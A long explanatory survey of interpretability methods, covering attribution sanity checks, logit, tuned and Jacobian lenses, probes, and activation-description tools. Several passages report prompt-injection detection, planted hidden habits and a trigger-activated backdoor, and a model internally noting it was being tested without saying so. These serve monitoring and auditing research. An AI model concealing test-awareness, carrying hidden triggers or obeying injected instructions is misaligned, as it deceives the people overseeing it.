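- Batch normalisation is simple after training, because its fixed scaling can merge with the weights of a neighbouring convolution. Layer normalisation calculates its scale from the input, so a rule must decide whether the numbers that set the scale deserve any relevance.
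- Attention multiplies two things that both depend on the input, the attention weights and the values. AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, gives half the relevance to each and uses a linear approximation for the step that turns comparisons into weights.

Software has often been slow to support new architectures. One widely used LRP program couldn't run on any of the eight networks in a 2026 benchmark, because each network had at least one layer for which the program had no rule.

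### The randomisation tests of 2018

Early on, people often judged attribution methods by how convincing their maps looked. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed replacing a network's trained weights with random numbers to see whether the map changes. They randomised Inception-v3 in 17 stages, starting at the output, and also randomised layers individually. In another test, they trained small networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared the maps with those from normally trained networks.

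Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, while guided backpropagation failed. The results for integrated gradients depended on how the researchers measured similarity. The outline of a bird was still visible after they randomised several blocks, but the rank correlation between the signed maps dropped to zero almost immediately. The outline remained visible because the method multiplies gradients by the image, which randomisation does not change.

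Convolution can also produce outlines without any training. Adebayo and colleagues showed this for a network with one random filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby positions are active after the ReLU. That pattern, and so the gradient, is the same for every pixel in a uniform area but changes at an edge. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no network, gave maps strikingly similar to some of the attribution maps.

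### Why some maps ignore the later layers

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) reported a bug in the 2018 code that had kept guided backpropagation's maps identical when the early layers were random. With the bug fixed, the maps still didn't change when only the last layer was random. Neither did the maps from most versions of LRP.

The reason is clearest for the variant that counts only positive contributions. In this variant, each layer multiplies the relevance by a table of non-negative numbers, and repeating this brings different starting points closer together. For example, suppose one class starts with all its relevance on the first of two units, (1, 0), and another starts with (0, 1). Each layer sends 60% of a unit's relevance to the matching unit below and 40% to the other.

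| Layers passed | First class | Second class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) |

After three layers, the explanations for the two classes are nearly the same. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, the product of a long chain of non-negative matrices converges to a single direction. The last layers then affect only the strength of the map, and that difference disappears when the program rescales the map for display. Ordinary gradients don't converge like this, because their calculation uses weights that can be negative.

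To measure the effect, they started with two random sets of relevance values near the output of VGG-16 and ResNet-50 and compared them as they passed back through each network. For nearly all the modified methods, the two sets became almost parallel, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. The main exception was DeepLIFT, which compares activations with those for a reference image and lets positive and negative relevance affect each other. When the researchers blocked this exchange, DeepLIFT converged too. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found DeepLIFT sensitive to randomised weights.

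One attempted fix worked better on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50. It uses the basic LRP rule in the fully connected layers and, in the convolutional layers, the variants that weight positive contributions more heavily. VGG-16 has three fully connected layers, so its maps responded to randomisation, although mainly whole areas became brighter or darker. ResNet-50 has only one fully connected layer, preceded by average pooling. In the backward pass, pooling gives the same relevance to all 49 positions of the final 7×7 grid, and a few 3×3 convolutions are then enough to mix the whole grid.

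Sixt and colleagues suggest that people missed the problem partly because most ImageNet photographs show one main object, so a map that ignores the class still highlights the right object. It was also easy to blame the network for a strange map when the technique was at fault.

### Limits of the randomisation tests

The randomisation tests have weaknesses too. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) covered the parts of photographs that each method scored highest with blurred patches and measured how far the class score fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did better than plain gradients, the reverse of their order in those tests. Several of the researchers had helped invent LRP and so had a stake in the result, but their arguments are easy to check.

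One argument against testing attribution methods by randomising a network's weights is that a method can look sensitive to the weights simply by being erratic, because the usual similarity score is close to zero for two unrelated noisy maps. Another is that randomising the later layers leaves the earlier ones unchanged. If the earlier layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no later layer can make the grass affect the output, so a faithful map should leave it blank both before and after randomisation.

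The third argument concerns residual connections. Binder and colleagues randomised one convolution in the last block of ResNet-34 and found that the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the originals, because the shortcut still carried most of the signal. They then used LRP to separate the parts of the map that came through each path. The part from the shortcut hardly changed, while the part from the random weights changed a lot but was too weak to have much effect on the whole map. The map was therefore right to stay nearly the same, but the test would count this as a failure. VGG has no shortcuts, so the same method could look more sensitive when tested on it.

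Binder and colleagues conclude that the tests can show whether randomisation has any effect on a map, but shouldn't be used to rank the methods that pass. This seems right, and it doesn't undermine the explanation by Sixt and colleagues, which is based on how relevance passes backwards and not on similarity scores. The results also depend on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), guided backpropagation passed a modified test in which images contained several objects and only one determined the label.

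*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) instead proposes that the maps from modified backpropagation methods represent the input information behind a decision, not the importance of each pixel.

Recent versions of the randomisation test still give mixed results. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG-16 and found that an LRP variant was more sensitive when applied at a late layer than at early ones. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), two measures of a vision transformer's built-in maps gave conflicting results. The maps before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which suggests they failed the test, but their top 10% of patches overlapped by only 10.9%, about what chance would produce.

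### Eight networks under one protocol

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, August 2026) is the broadest comparison across architectures. It applied 13 attribution methods to eight trained image classifiers, or backbones, using the same 1,000 photographs and rescaling all the maps in the same way. Each map explained the class the network predicted. Two of the methods, AttnLRP and attention rollout (which multiplies attention weights from layer to layer), worked only on the standard vision transformer, ViT-B/16. The other 11 ran on every backbone.

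The main measure of location was the pointing game, which counts how often a map's highest-scoring pixel falls inside a rectangle around the object. The rectangles were easy to hit because they covered 59% of the average image, and a random point scored 0.61. Nishankar and colleagues therefore also measured, for six of the methods, the share of a map's total score that falls inside the object's exact outline. A random map scores 0.18 on this stricter measure.

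They ranked the 11 methods by pointing game score on each backbone and correlated the rankings between backbones. The average correlation was 0.35 (95% interval 0.21 to 0.48), where 1 would mean the methods kept the same order on every backbone. Shuffled rankings gave 0.00 ± 0.06. A method's rank on one backbone therefore only weakly predicts its rank on another.

Two of the eight backbones behind this average are versions of EfficientViT, which uses linear attention. Standard attention compares every pair of tokens, whereas linear attention rearranges the calculation so that the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of tokens. Calculated from the published scores, the average correlation is about 0.63 among the other six backbones and 0.67 between the two EfficientViTs, but roughly zero between the two groups. Most of the disagreement comes from Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++.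 Without these two methods, the average over all eight backbones rises to about 0.60, and the correlation between ResNet-50 and the larger EfficientViT rises from 0.17 to 0.87.

The table compares Grad-CAM with VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the image.

| Backbone | How it combines positions | Grad-CAM, rectangle | Grad-CAM, outline | VarGrad, outline |
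|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolution | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | Attention over the whole image | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | Attention within windows | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | Attention with fewer keys and values | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | Attention within blocks and across a sparse grid | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | Convolution and attention | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
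| EfficientViT-B1 | Linear attention | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | Linear attention | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.57 |

When maps were scored against rectangles, Grad-CAM came first or joint first on five backbones, three times with a perfect score. With exact outlines, even its best maps put only 60% of their total on the object, and VarGrad beat it on three backbones and tied with it on two. Nishankar and colleagues call Grad-CAM's dominance largely an artefact of the rectangles. That is a little too strong, since Grad-CAM still clearly leads VarGrad on ViT-B/16, Swin-B and MaxViT-S. Grad-CAM is imprecise partly because several backbones end in a 7×7 grid, so each cell of its map covers a 32×32-pixel square of the image.

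EfficientViT also has a 7×7 grid, so a missing spatial map can't explain Grad-CAM's failure there. Nishankar and colleagues found that its final features were much flatter across the image than Swin's. Over 20 images, the standard deviation of feature strength was 0.29 of the mean, compared with 0.56 for Swin. They attribute this flatness to linear attention, which lets every position draw on the whole image. But ViT-B/16's attention does too, and Grad-CAM works well on that model. MobileViT-v2 also uses a form of attention whose computation grows linearly with the number of positions, and Grad-CAM got a perfect rectangle score on it. Flat features may well be the cause of the failure, but the benchmark doesn't show that linear attention always produces them.

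Grad-CAM++ failed on ViT-B/16, where its pointing score was 0.49, compared with 0.97 on ResNet-50. It weights each position by a ratio of higher-order derivatives. This ratio is well behaved when average pooling leads straight to the classifier, but on ViT-B/16 its denominator can come close to zero, which makes the weights extremely large. Nishankar and colleagues also measured how much maps changed when they altered the image slightly. Grad-CAM++ scored 0.19 on ResNet-50 and 17.18 on ViT-B/16 (lower is steadier). On Swin-B, where attention stays within small windows, it was as steady as Grad-CAM. Attention rollout was the steadiest method on ViT-B/16, at 0.09, but its maps were nearly flat and pointed to the object barely more often than chance.

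The benchmark provides much weaker evidence about faithfulness. One measure correlates each map's scores with the drop in the network's output when parts of the image are hidden. The average correlations all lay between −0.072 and 0.085, and the differences between methods were not statistically significant (p = 0.57). A second measure changed sign from one backbone to another. The clear results therefore concern whether maps highlight objects, which a faithful map shouldn't always do. Ghiasi and colleagues found that vision transformers can often classify a photograph with its main object hidden, so some of their decisions must depend on the background.

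The comparison between architectures has other limits. The backbones range from about 9 million to 88 million weights, so size could account for some of the differences. All the results come from a single random seed, which matters most for methods that add noise. For example, VarGrad's instability score of 73.5 on Swin-B comes largely from a handful of images. Implementation also affects the scores. When Nishankar and colleagues reran Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16 with a simpler program and 100 images, its instability fell from 1.94 to 0.27, about the same as on ResNet-50. They tried Grad-CAM only on each backbone's standard layer, so a different layer might work better on EfficientViT.

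### Moving a trained explainer between networks

Another approach, used by Schinagl and colleagues in April 2026, trains a second network to draw the maps instead of using hand-written rules. This explainer processes an image with a large pretrained vision model and outputs a score for every pixel. During training, a program removes the highest-scoring regions from the image, or adds them to a blank one, and measures how the classifier's confidence changes. If the map is good, confidence falls quickly as regions are removed and rises quickly as they are added. The test score is the average confidence while adding regions minus the average confidence while removing them.

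Each classifier normally needs its own explainer, which takes about four and a half hours to train on four graphics processors. Schinagl and colleagues tested whether an explainer trained for one vision transformer would work on another. The two classifiers, ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, differ mainly in patch size.

| Classifier explained | Its own explainer | The other's explainer | The other's, after three adjustment steps |
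|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.715 | 0.650 | 0.739 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.723 | 0.683 | 0.737 |

The borrowed explainer lost 9% of the score in one direction and 6% in the other. Three quick adjustment steps on each test image, using gradients from the new classifier, more than recovered the loss. This comparison favors the borrowed explainer, because the classifier's own explainer had no adjustment steps in this table. With those steps, the classifier's own explainer scored 0.756 on ViT-B/16 in what appears to be the same test.

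The result could mean that the two classifiers rely on much the same parts of an image, as Schinagl and colleagues suggest for networks that classify correctly. It could also mean that the explainer has mostly learned where objects tend to be, which would help with almost any accurate classifier. The researchers didn't test transfer between a convolutional network and a transformer. A separate explainer they trained for ConvNeXt with the same method outperformed Grad-CAM on most measures.

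A further experiment helps to separate these explanations. Schinagl and colleagues retrained ViT-B/16 with a small white circle in every training photograph of sunglasses, until it recognised all the sunglasses images that had the circle. When they applied the original network's explainer to the retrained one, it still highlighted the usual features of the class. The map moved towards the circle only as the adjustment steps used the retrained network's own gradients. The evidence is a set of example images without measurements, but it suggests that an explainer built for one network can miss what is unusual about another.

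## Reading the intermediate layers of language models

Attribution methods trace an output back to parts of the input. Researchers who study language models often also want to know what a model has computed by an intermediate layer. One way to find out is to convert the residual stream at that layer into tokens. This works well at some depths and in some model families, but gives unrelated tokens in others.

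### Why an early layer can produce words

Each layer ℓ of a transformer adds an update F_ℓ to the residual stream h:

h_{ℓ+1} = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ)

After the last layer, L, the model normalises the stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score. Starting from an intermediate layer, the final scores are

scores = W_U norm(h_ℓ + F_ℓ + F_{ℓ+1} + … + F_L)

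The logit lens leaves out the later updates and converts the scores into probabilities:

logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, which doesn't change the number of entries in the vector. The logit lens can therefore apply the model's output step at any depth without training. In VGG, an intermediate array usually has the wrong shape for the final classifier.

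Suppose a model has a three-word vocabulary, a two-dimensional residual stream and no normalisation. The rows of its unembedding matrix W_U are (1, 0) for "Paris", (0, 1) for "Rome" and (−1, −1) for "cheese". The prompt is a question about which city has the Eiffel Tower, and the second and third layers each add (2, 0) to the stream.

| After layer | Stream | Scores for Paris, Rome, cheese | Probabilities |
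|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1) | 0, 1, −1 | 24%, 67%, 9% |
| 2 | (2, 1) | 2, 1, −3 | 73%, 27%, under 1% |
| 3 | (4, 1) | 4, 1, −5 | 95%, 5%, under 1% |

The last row is the model's real output. The first two show that "Rome" was ahead after one layer and "Paris" after two.

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 and found that GPT-2's intermediate predictions moved fairly steadily towards its final answer, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) recount in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. But Barez and colleagues note that when a model has to continue a complicated pattern, the probabilities can stay spread over many tokens until the last few layers.

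*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) lists some later findings from decoding intermediate layers. Multilingual models pass through an English-like stage before they produce text in another language. When a prompt contains worked examples with wrong answers, the examples disrupt the model's prediction only after a critical layer.

### Where the logit lens fails

The training loss depends only on the final output, so an early layer doesn't have to store information in the form that the output step uses. It can use any form that the later layers can read, and each of those layers has its own weights for reading it. A later layer can also change the format of the whole residual stream by adding the difference between the new version and the old one.

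In the toy model, suppose the stream after the second layer is (−1, 2), and the third layer rotates it a quarter turn, from (a, b) to (b, −a), by adding (3, −1). The final stream is (2, 1), which gives "Paris" a probability of 73%. But the logit lens, applied after the second layer, produces scores of −1, 2 and −1, which give "Rome" a probability of 91%. The stream after the second layer already contained all the information needed for the right answer, but in a different format.

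Real models have similar problems. Belrose and colleagues tested the lens on a passage with GPT-Neo-2.7B and got no understandable predictions before layer 21, even with an extended version that keeps the model's last layer. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the lens's top prediction was often the input token itself.

Even readable predictions can be misleading. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities for each token over a large sample of text and compared them with the averages for the model's real output. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits. The final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared differed by only 0.0068 bits, although one model is about 75 times the size of the other. A change in the lens's top token from one layer to the next may therefore reflect a change of format rather than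 progress towards an answer.

Belrose and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing the layers' covariance matrices, which record how much each number in the stream varies and which numbers vary together. In Pythia 12B, two numbers that started to vary enormously at layer 4 dominated the comparison. Without those two, layers were steadily less alike the farther apart they were. The covariance often changed sharply at the final layer, whose format the logit lens assumes.

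Shone and Dunlap found more stability when they moved the outputs of individual neurons to other layers. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This finding is compatible with the covariance results, because the directions that vary most can change as later layers add new kinds of content, even if each direction keeps its meaning. But it suggests that the toy example, in which the format changes completely, exaggerates what usually happens.

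The position of the normalisation step also affects whether these techniques work. The original transformer normalised the stream itself after every addition, so its final state was not a plain sum of updates. Most newer language models normalise only the copy of the stream that each layer reads. The logit lens and its trained successor were designed mainly for this arrangement.

### A learned correction for each layer

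The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced, adds a translator between each layer and the output step:

tuned lens(h_ℓ) = logit lens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

The matrix A_ℓ converts the layer's format into the final one. The vector b_ℓ represents what the later layers add on average, which the logit lens wrongly treats as zero. In the toy model, A_ℓ would be the quarter turn and b_ℓ would be zero, and the lens would correctly give "Paris" a probability of 73% after the second layer.

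Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts only the translators, to minimise

E[ KL( model's final probabilities ‖ tuned lens probabilities ) ]

where KL is a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities that is zero only when they match. Each translator starts out making no change, so the tuned lens starts out identical to the logit lens. It then trains for 250 steps on about 262,000 tokens each. A full set of translators takes less than an hour on a machine with eight graphics processors.

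Belrose and colleagues tested models with up to 20 billion parameters. The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted text better at every layer of the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B. It also worked on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, so they could repeat the experiment with wrong worked examples on models where the logit lens was useless. In all three models they tried, accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last layer.

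"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" also tests the tuned lens on detecting prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in a model's input. The injected instructions told Pythia 12B to ignore its task and print a wrong answer, and a program was trained to recognise unusual sequences of predictions across the layers. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, switching from the logit lens to the tuned lens raised one version of this detector's score from 0.61 to 1.00 on a set of yes-or-no questions, but lowered it from 0.70 to 0.64 on a set of science questions. A simpler detector that used the middle layer's activations without a lens did at least as well as the tuned lens on all but one of the nine tasks. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the tuned lens improves on the logit lens, but weaker evidence that detecting attacks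 requires a lens.

Another test measured the depth at which a model's top prediction stops changing. Questions that the model learns to answer late in training should need more layers. This relationship was stronger with the tuned lens than with the logit lens on 8 of 11 tasks. On one of these, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens, so a researcher using only the logit lens would have concluded that questions learned later need fewer layers.

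### Does the translator add information of its own?

A trained translator might work out the answer itself rather than show what the model has computed. A probe trained on correct answers can learn patterns that the model never uses. Belrose and colleagues reply that they train their translators to match the model's own output, right or wrong, so training does not reward them for learning anything the model has not learned.

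"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" tested whether the tuned lens relies on the same information as the model. It searched for the directions in the residual stream whose removal changed the lens's predictions most, then removed the same directions from the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens but a small effect on the model.

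A later objection, which is harder to answer, is that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the final answer when a prompt requires an unstated intermediate step. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), makes this argument, according to the summary in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026). Suppose a model has to name the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A middle layer might represent France, and later layers turn this into "Paris". The translator's training rewards it for predicting "Paris" as early as possible, so it can learn that a representation of France usually leads to "Paris". The lens would then show a word that the model hadn't yet reached.

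The removal test doesn't rule this out. Removing the representation of France would change both the lens's prediction and the model's answer, so the lens would pass the test even if it had attached the wrong word to that representation. The tuned lens is therefore good for estimating how early in the layers a model's final answer becomes predictable, but poor for listing the intermediate steps.

### The Jacobian lens

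Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, replaced the learned translator with a measurement of cause and effect. A small change to the stream at one layer passes through the remaining layers and alters the final stream, both at the same token and at later ones. The Jacobian matrix ∂h_final/∂h_ℓ describes this effect. They average it over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ], for all positions t′ ≥ t

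Jacobian lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

In the toy model, the Jacobian of the third layer is the quarter turn, so this lens and the tuned lens would agree. The two lenses can differ when the model uses an intermediate concept to reach a different final answer. Strengthening a representation of France will make a model more likely to say "France" in most contexts, even if it leads to "Paris" in a particular prompt. Averaging over many prompts picks out the more general effect.

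Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The Jacobian lens produced words such as "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. In the last few layers, it produced the next number in the count instead.

The lens is still useful only in a limited range of layers, which Barez and colleagues put at about 38–92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5. The words it produces are mostly noise in earlier layers and mostly repeat the coming output in later ones. Correcting for changes in format evidently can't fix the early layers, which may not contain much to decode because the stream starts out holding little more than the identity of the current token. The lens also produces only single tokens, so it can't directly represent a concept that takes several.

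Averaging can also make the lens miss a direction whose effects cancel out, such as one that makes a word more likely in half of all contexts and less likely in the other half. Some token positions produce very noisy Jacobians. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version called the J++ lens that groups similar activations, calculates a Jacobian for each group and largely discards the groups that give poor results. It found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens did, though they present this as preliminary work. The LessWrong post *J Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* describes an unsuccessful attempt to get the original lens to work on a much smaller and older model.

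### Planted behaviours and the choice of layer

It is hard to tell whether a technique has found the right information in a layer unless the right answer is known. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) therefore trained small language models to have odd habits. Some models treated false facts about baking cakes as true, some favoured Italian food, and some mentioned submarines whenever the subject was military. The researchers then tested whether interpretability techniques could reveal each habit from unrelated text.

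For the logit lens, they used OLMo2-1B, which has 16 layers, and read layers 7, 14 and 15 (the middle layer and the last two, counting from zero). They subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's and applied the lens to the difference. A language model that had been told the habit then judged which of the 100 most probable tokens were related to it. The table shows the total probability of the related tokens, averaged over token positions. Each range covers models trained by different methods.

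| Planted habit | Layer 7 | Layer 14 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False cake facts | 0.01–0.05% | 0.01–0.4% | 0–2.4% |
| Italian food | 0.04–2.4% | 0–1.9% | 0.002–1.0% |
| Submarines | 0.005–0.05% | 0.3–10% | 3–69% |

To estimate how much of this was noise, Szablewski and colleagues had each habit's judge score models with a different habit. They describe the layer 7 scores as at or below this noise floor, except for a weak signal for submarines. They conclude that the lens often works much better on later layers.

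That conclusion depends mostly on the submarine models. For Italian food, six of the seven models had their highest raw score at layer 7. Those scores may well be noise, as the researchers say, but if they are, the same models' later and mostly lower scores are not good evidence that late layers work. The false cake facts were hard to find anywhere except in the last layer of two models.

The lens also needed the original model for comparison. When Szablewski and colleagues applied it to the trained models alone, the related tokens never reached 0.1% of the probability at any of the three layers. This isn't surprising, because the lens mostly predicts the next word, and "submarine" is an unlikely next word in a conversation about something else.

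No single layer was consistently best for steering. The researchers added the average difference in activations back into the trained model at one layer, which should exaggerate whatever training had changed. A second language model then read the resulting text and guessed the habit. Its guesses for Italian food were considerably better when the researchers steered the middle layer, while later layers worked better for submarines.

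Differences between the habits could explain this. A vector added near the end of a model has few layers left to pass through, so it can do little except make particular words more likely. That is enough to reveal an obsession with submarines. A preference for Italian food can be expressed in many different words, and may need more layers to develop into a recommendation. Szablewski and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and they tried only three layers, two of them adjacent.

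These results make it hard to choose a layer in advance. Earlier work on planted behaviours concentrated on the middle layer, where the logit lens would have missed the submarines almost completely. Always using the last layers would have weakened steering for Italian food. Szablewski and colleagues report the best result from the layers they tried, which is a fair way to compare models, but an auditor who doesn't know the hidden behaviour can't tell which layer gave the best result.

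Reading every layer avoids having to choose among them but produces more false alarms. If each layer had a 5% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, an auditor would get at least one false alarm 14% of the time when reading three layers and 56% when reading 16. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real figures would be lower. A sensible compromise is to choose a few layers spread across the model's depth before looking at any results, and to set the noise floor for all of them together.

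### Probes at different depths

A linear probe learns its own weights for each layer, so it doesn't need the layer to share a format with the output step and can succeed in early layers where the logit lens fails. But a probe trained on one layer may not work on another. The tuned lens gives some idea of how quickly performance drops between layers. When Belrose and colleagues applied a translator trained on one layer to other layers, its predictions were only a little worse on nearby layers, and the loss grew as the layers' covariances became less alike (a rank correlation of −0.78).

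The layer where a probe is most accurate isn't necessarily the layer that represents the property most clearly. A flexible probe can do well by memorising its training examples, and this may be easier in some layers than in others. A common check is to train a second probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy:

selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

Suppose a probe for parts of speech scores 90% at layer 4 and 85% at layer 12, while a probe trained on random labels scores 80% and 55%. The selectivity, which is the gap between the two probes' scores, is 10 points at layer 4 and 30 at layer 12, so layer 12 ranks higher by selectivity despite its lower accuracy. Barez and colleagues recommend publishing the trend over all layers as well as the peak.

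There is a further complication at late layers. The residual stream keeps whatever earlier layers have added unless a later layer cancels it, so a probe may find information that the model has already finished using. Researchers can test for this by removing the probe's direction w from the activations h and checking whether the model's behaviour changes:

h̃ = h − (hᵀw / ‖w‖²) w

For example, if h is (5, 0) and w is (0.6, 0.8), then hᵀw is 3 and h̃ is (3.2, −2.4), which the probe can't distinguish from the zero vector. If the model's behaviour gets worse after the removal, the model was probably using the information at that layer, unless the removal damaged something else. If its behaviour stays the same, the model might have had a second copy of the information elsewhere.

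None of this matters much if the aim is only to detect something. In a 2024 experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers studied a model that behaved normally until its prompt contained a trigger. They took the average difference in the model's activations between contrasting answers to a few questions, such as "yes" and "no" in reply to "Are you doing something dangerous?", and used it as a detector. It separated triggered from normal behaviour with a score above 0.99, where 1 is perfect. Such a detector needs only one good layer, which researchers can find by testing on known examples. Belrose and colleagues used the middle layer for their simpler detector because earlier work on detecting unusual inputs had the best results with middle layers.

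### Sparse autoencoders at different depths

A sparse autoencoder is also specific to the layer whose activations it was trained on. Training one for every layer takes a lot of compute, so researchers often use ready-made sets. Szablewski and colleagues used a single autoencoder with 16,384 features from Gemma Scope 2, a set released in 2025 for Google's Gemma 3 models. They applied it at layer 22 of a 26-layer model. They looked for features that had become more active after the model acquired its habit, and had a language model judge whether the features' published labels were relevant.

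With prompts unrelated to the habits, only one of 12 models scored above the noise floor (6.2% of active features were relevant, against a floor of 5.7%). With prompts about military matters, all five submarine models scored above the floor. So the autoencoder had relevant features, but they became active only when the prompt raised the subject, and an auditor would have to know which subject to try.

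This is weak evidence about depth because the researchers tested an autoencoder on only one layer, layer 22, which is about 85% of the way through the model. A different layer might have done better, as it did for steering, but the model's small size or poor feature labels could equally explain the result. The noise floors are also imprecise, because each came from only seven scores.

### Putting activations into words

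A lens can produce only a list of single tokens, but other tools use a language model to describe activations in sentences. One of the earliest, Patchscopes, copies a vector from the model's processing of one text into its processing of another. The second text might be "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", with the vector inserted at the question mark. The pattern makes the model likely to repeat whatever the vector represents.

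Patchscopes can take a vector from any layer and insert it at any layer, so the researcher has to choose two layers instead of one. The model was also not trained to read vectors inserted this way, and Barez and colleagues warn that it may lose or distort some of the information. LatentQA avoids this problem by training a copy of the model to answer questions about activations. Activation oracles extend this approach with more varied training data.

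Szablewski and colleagues used activation oracles at layers 7 and 14 of OLMo and at layers 12 and 24 of Gemma. On OLMo, both layers often worked, but sometimes one worked far better than the other, with no clear pattern as to which. False alarms were more common at the earlier layer. When they checked for habits a model didn't have, the estimated noise floor was as high as 6.4% at layer 7 and zero at layer 14. Nearly all the false alarms came from one prompt about a future ruled by intelligent machines, which probably led the oracle to talk about war.

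A fluent description can be correct yet add nothing to what a reader of the prompt already knows. Barez and colleagues report that these tools often reconstruct the original text from the activations and then guess at an explanation, as a person could after reading the text. Szablewski and colleagues largely avoided this problem because their prompts were unrelated to the planted habits and contained no clues to them.

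*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, describes a method that trains two copies of a language model. The first turns an activation from the residual stream into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. Leaving something important out of the description should make reconstruction harder.

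However, nothing in the training directly rewards descriptions for being true or readable, so the two copies could learn to use wording that helps with reconstruction but misleads a person. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models they tested. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases where the model represented that it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers checked these cases with other methods, which makes the cases more credible but doesn't show how often the descriptions are wrong.

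Demand for tools that read a model's intermediate layers is growing because its written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how it reaches an answer. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI also reports that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore moved away from trying to explain whole networks and towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Lindsey argues that the same trend makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

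## When a tool or finding carries over to another network

Researchers usually build a probe or lens for one model and start again for the next one. How much they can reuse depends on what they want to carry over. A feature carries over if the second network also has something that responds to the same input property, such as a curve. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them, so it carries over only if the second network also computes those features in the same way. A tool, such as a probe, carries over if it still works on the second network. The second network may represent the same feature along a different direction, in which case the feature carries over but the tool fails.

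### The same detectors in several image networks

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) claimed that similar features and circuits form across networks and tasks. As examples, they showed curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and a revised ResNet-50. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side and smoothness on the other, as at the edge of a sharp object against a blurred background. They also saw some of the same low-level features in networks trained on the Places dataset.

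Earlier researchers had found units in different networks whose activity rose and fell together. *Zoom In* treats this as inconclusive evidence that the units detect the same feature, because a fur detector and a dog-body detector would also be highly correlated. A better test is to establish what each unit responds to and then compare. The essay's own evidence fell short of that standard, and the essay calls it "anecdotal".

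The most thorough checks of curve detectors were on GoogLeNet. In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata and colleagues made synthetic images to activate its curve units and always got curves, even when they pushed the images to differ from one another. For one unit, Cammarata sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing how strongly each had activated it. The team also drew curves at many angles and radii, and some activated units up to 24 standard deviations above their average. Each unit preferred a particular orientation, and together the units covered all orientations. The team reports finding curve detectors in every vision network it explored in detail, but describes these tests only for GoogLeNet.

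*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert et al., 2021) compared circuits as well as features across networks. It reported 15 of these detectors in GoogLeNet's first Inception block, and similar single units in AlexNet, Inception-v4 and the revised ResNet-50. All were 29–33% of the way through their networks. This agreement is imprecise, at least for AlexNet, where the detectors are in the second layer and moving one layer either way would change the figure by about 14 percentage points.

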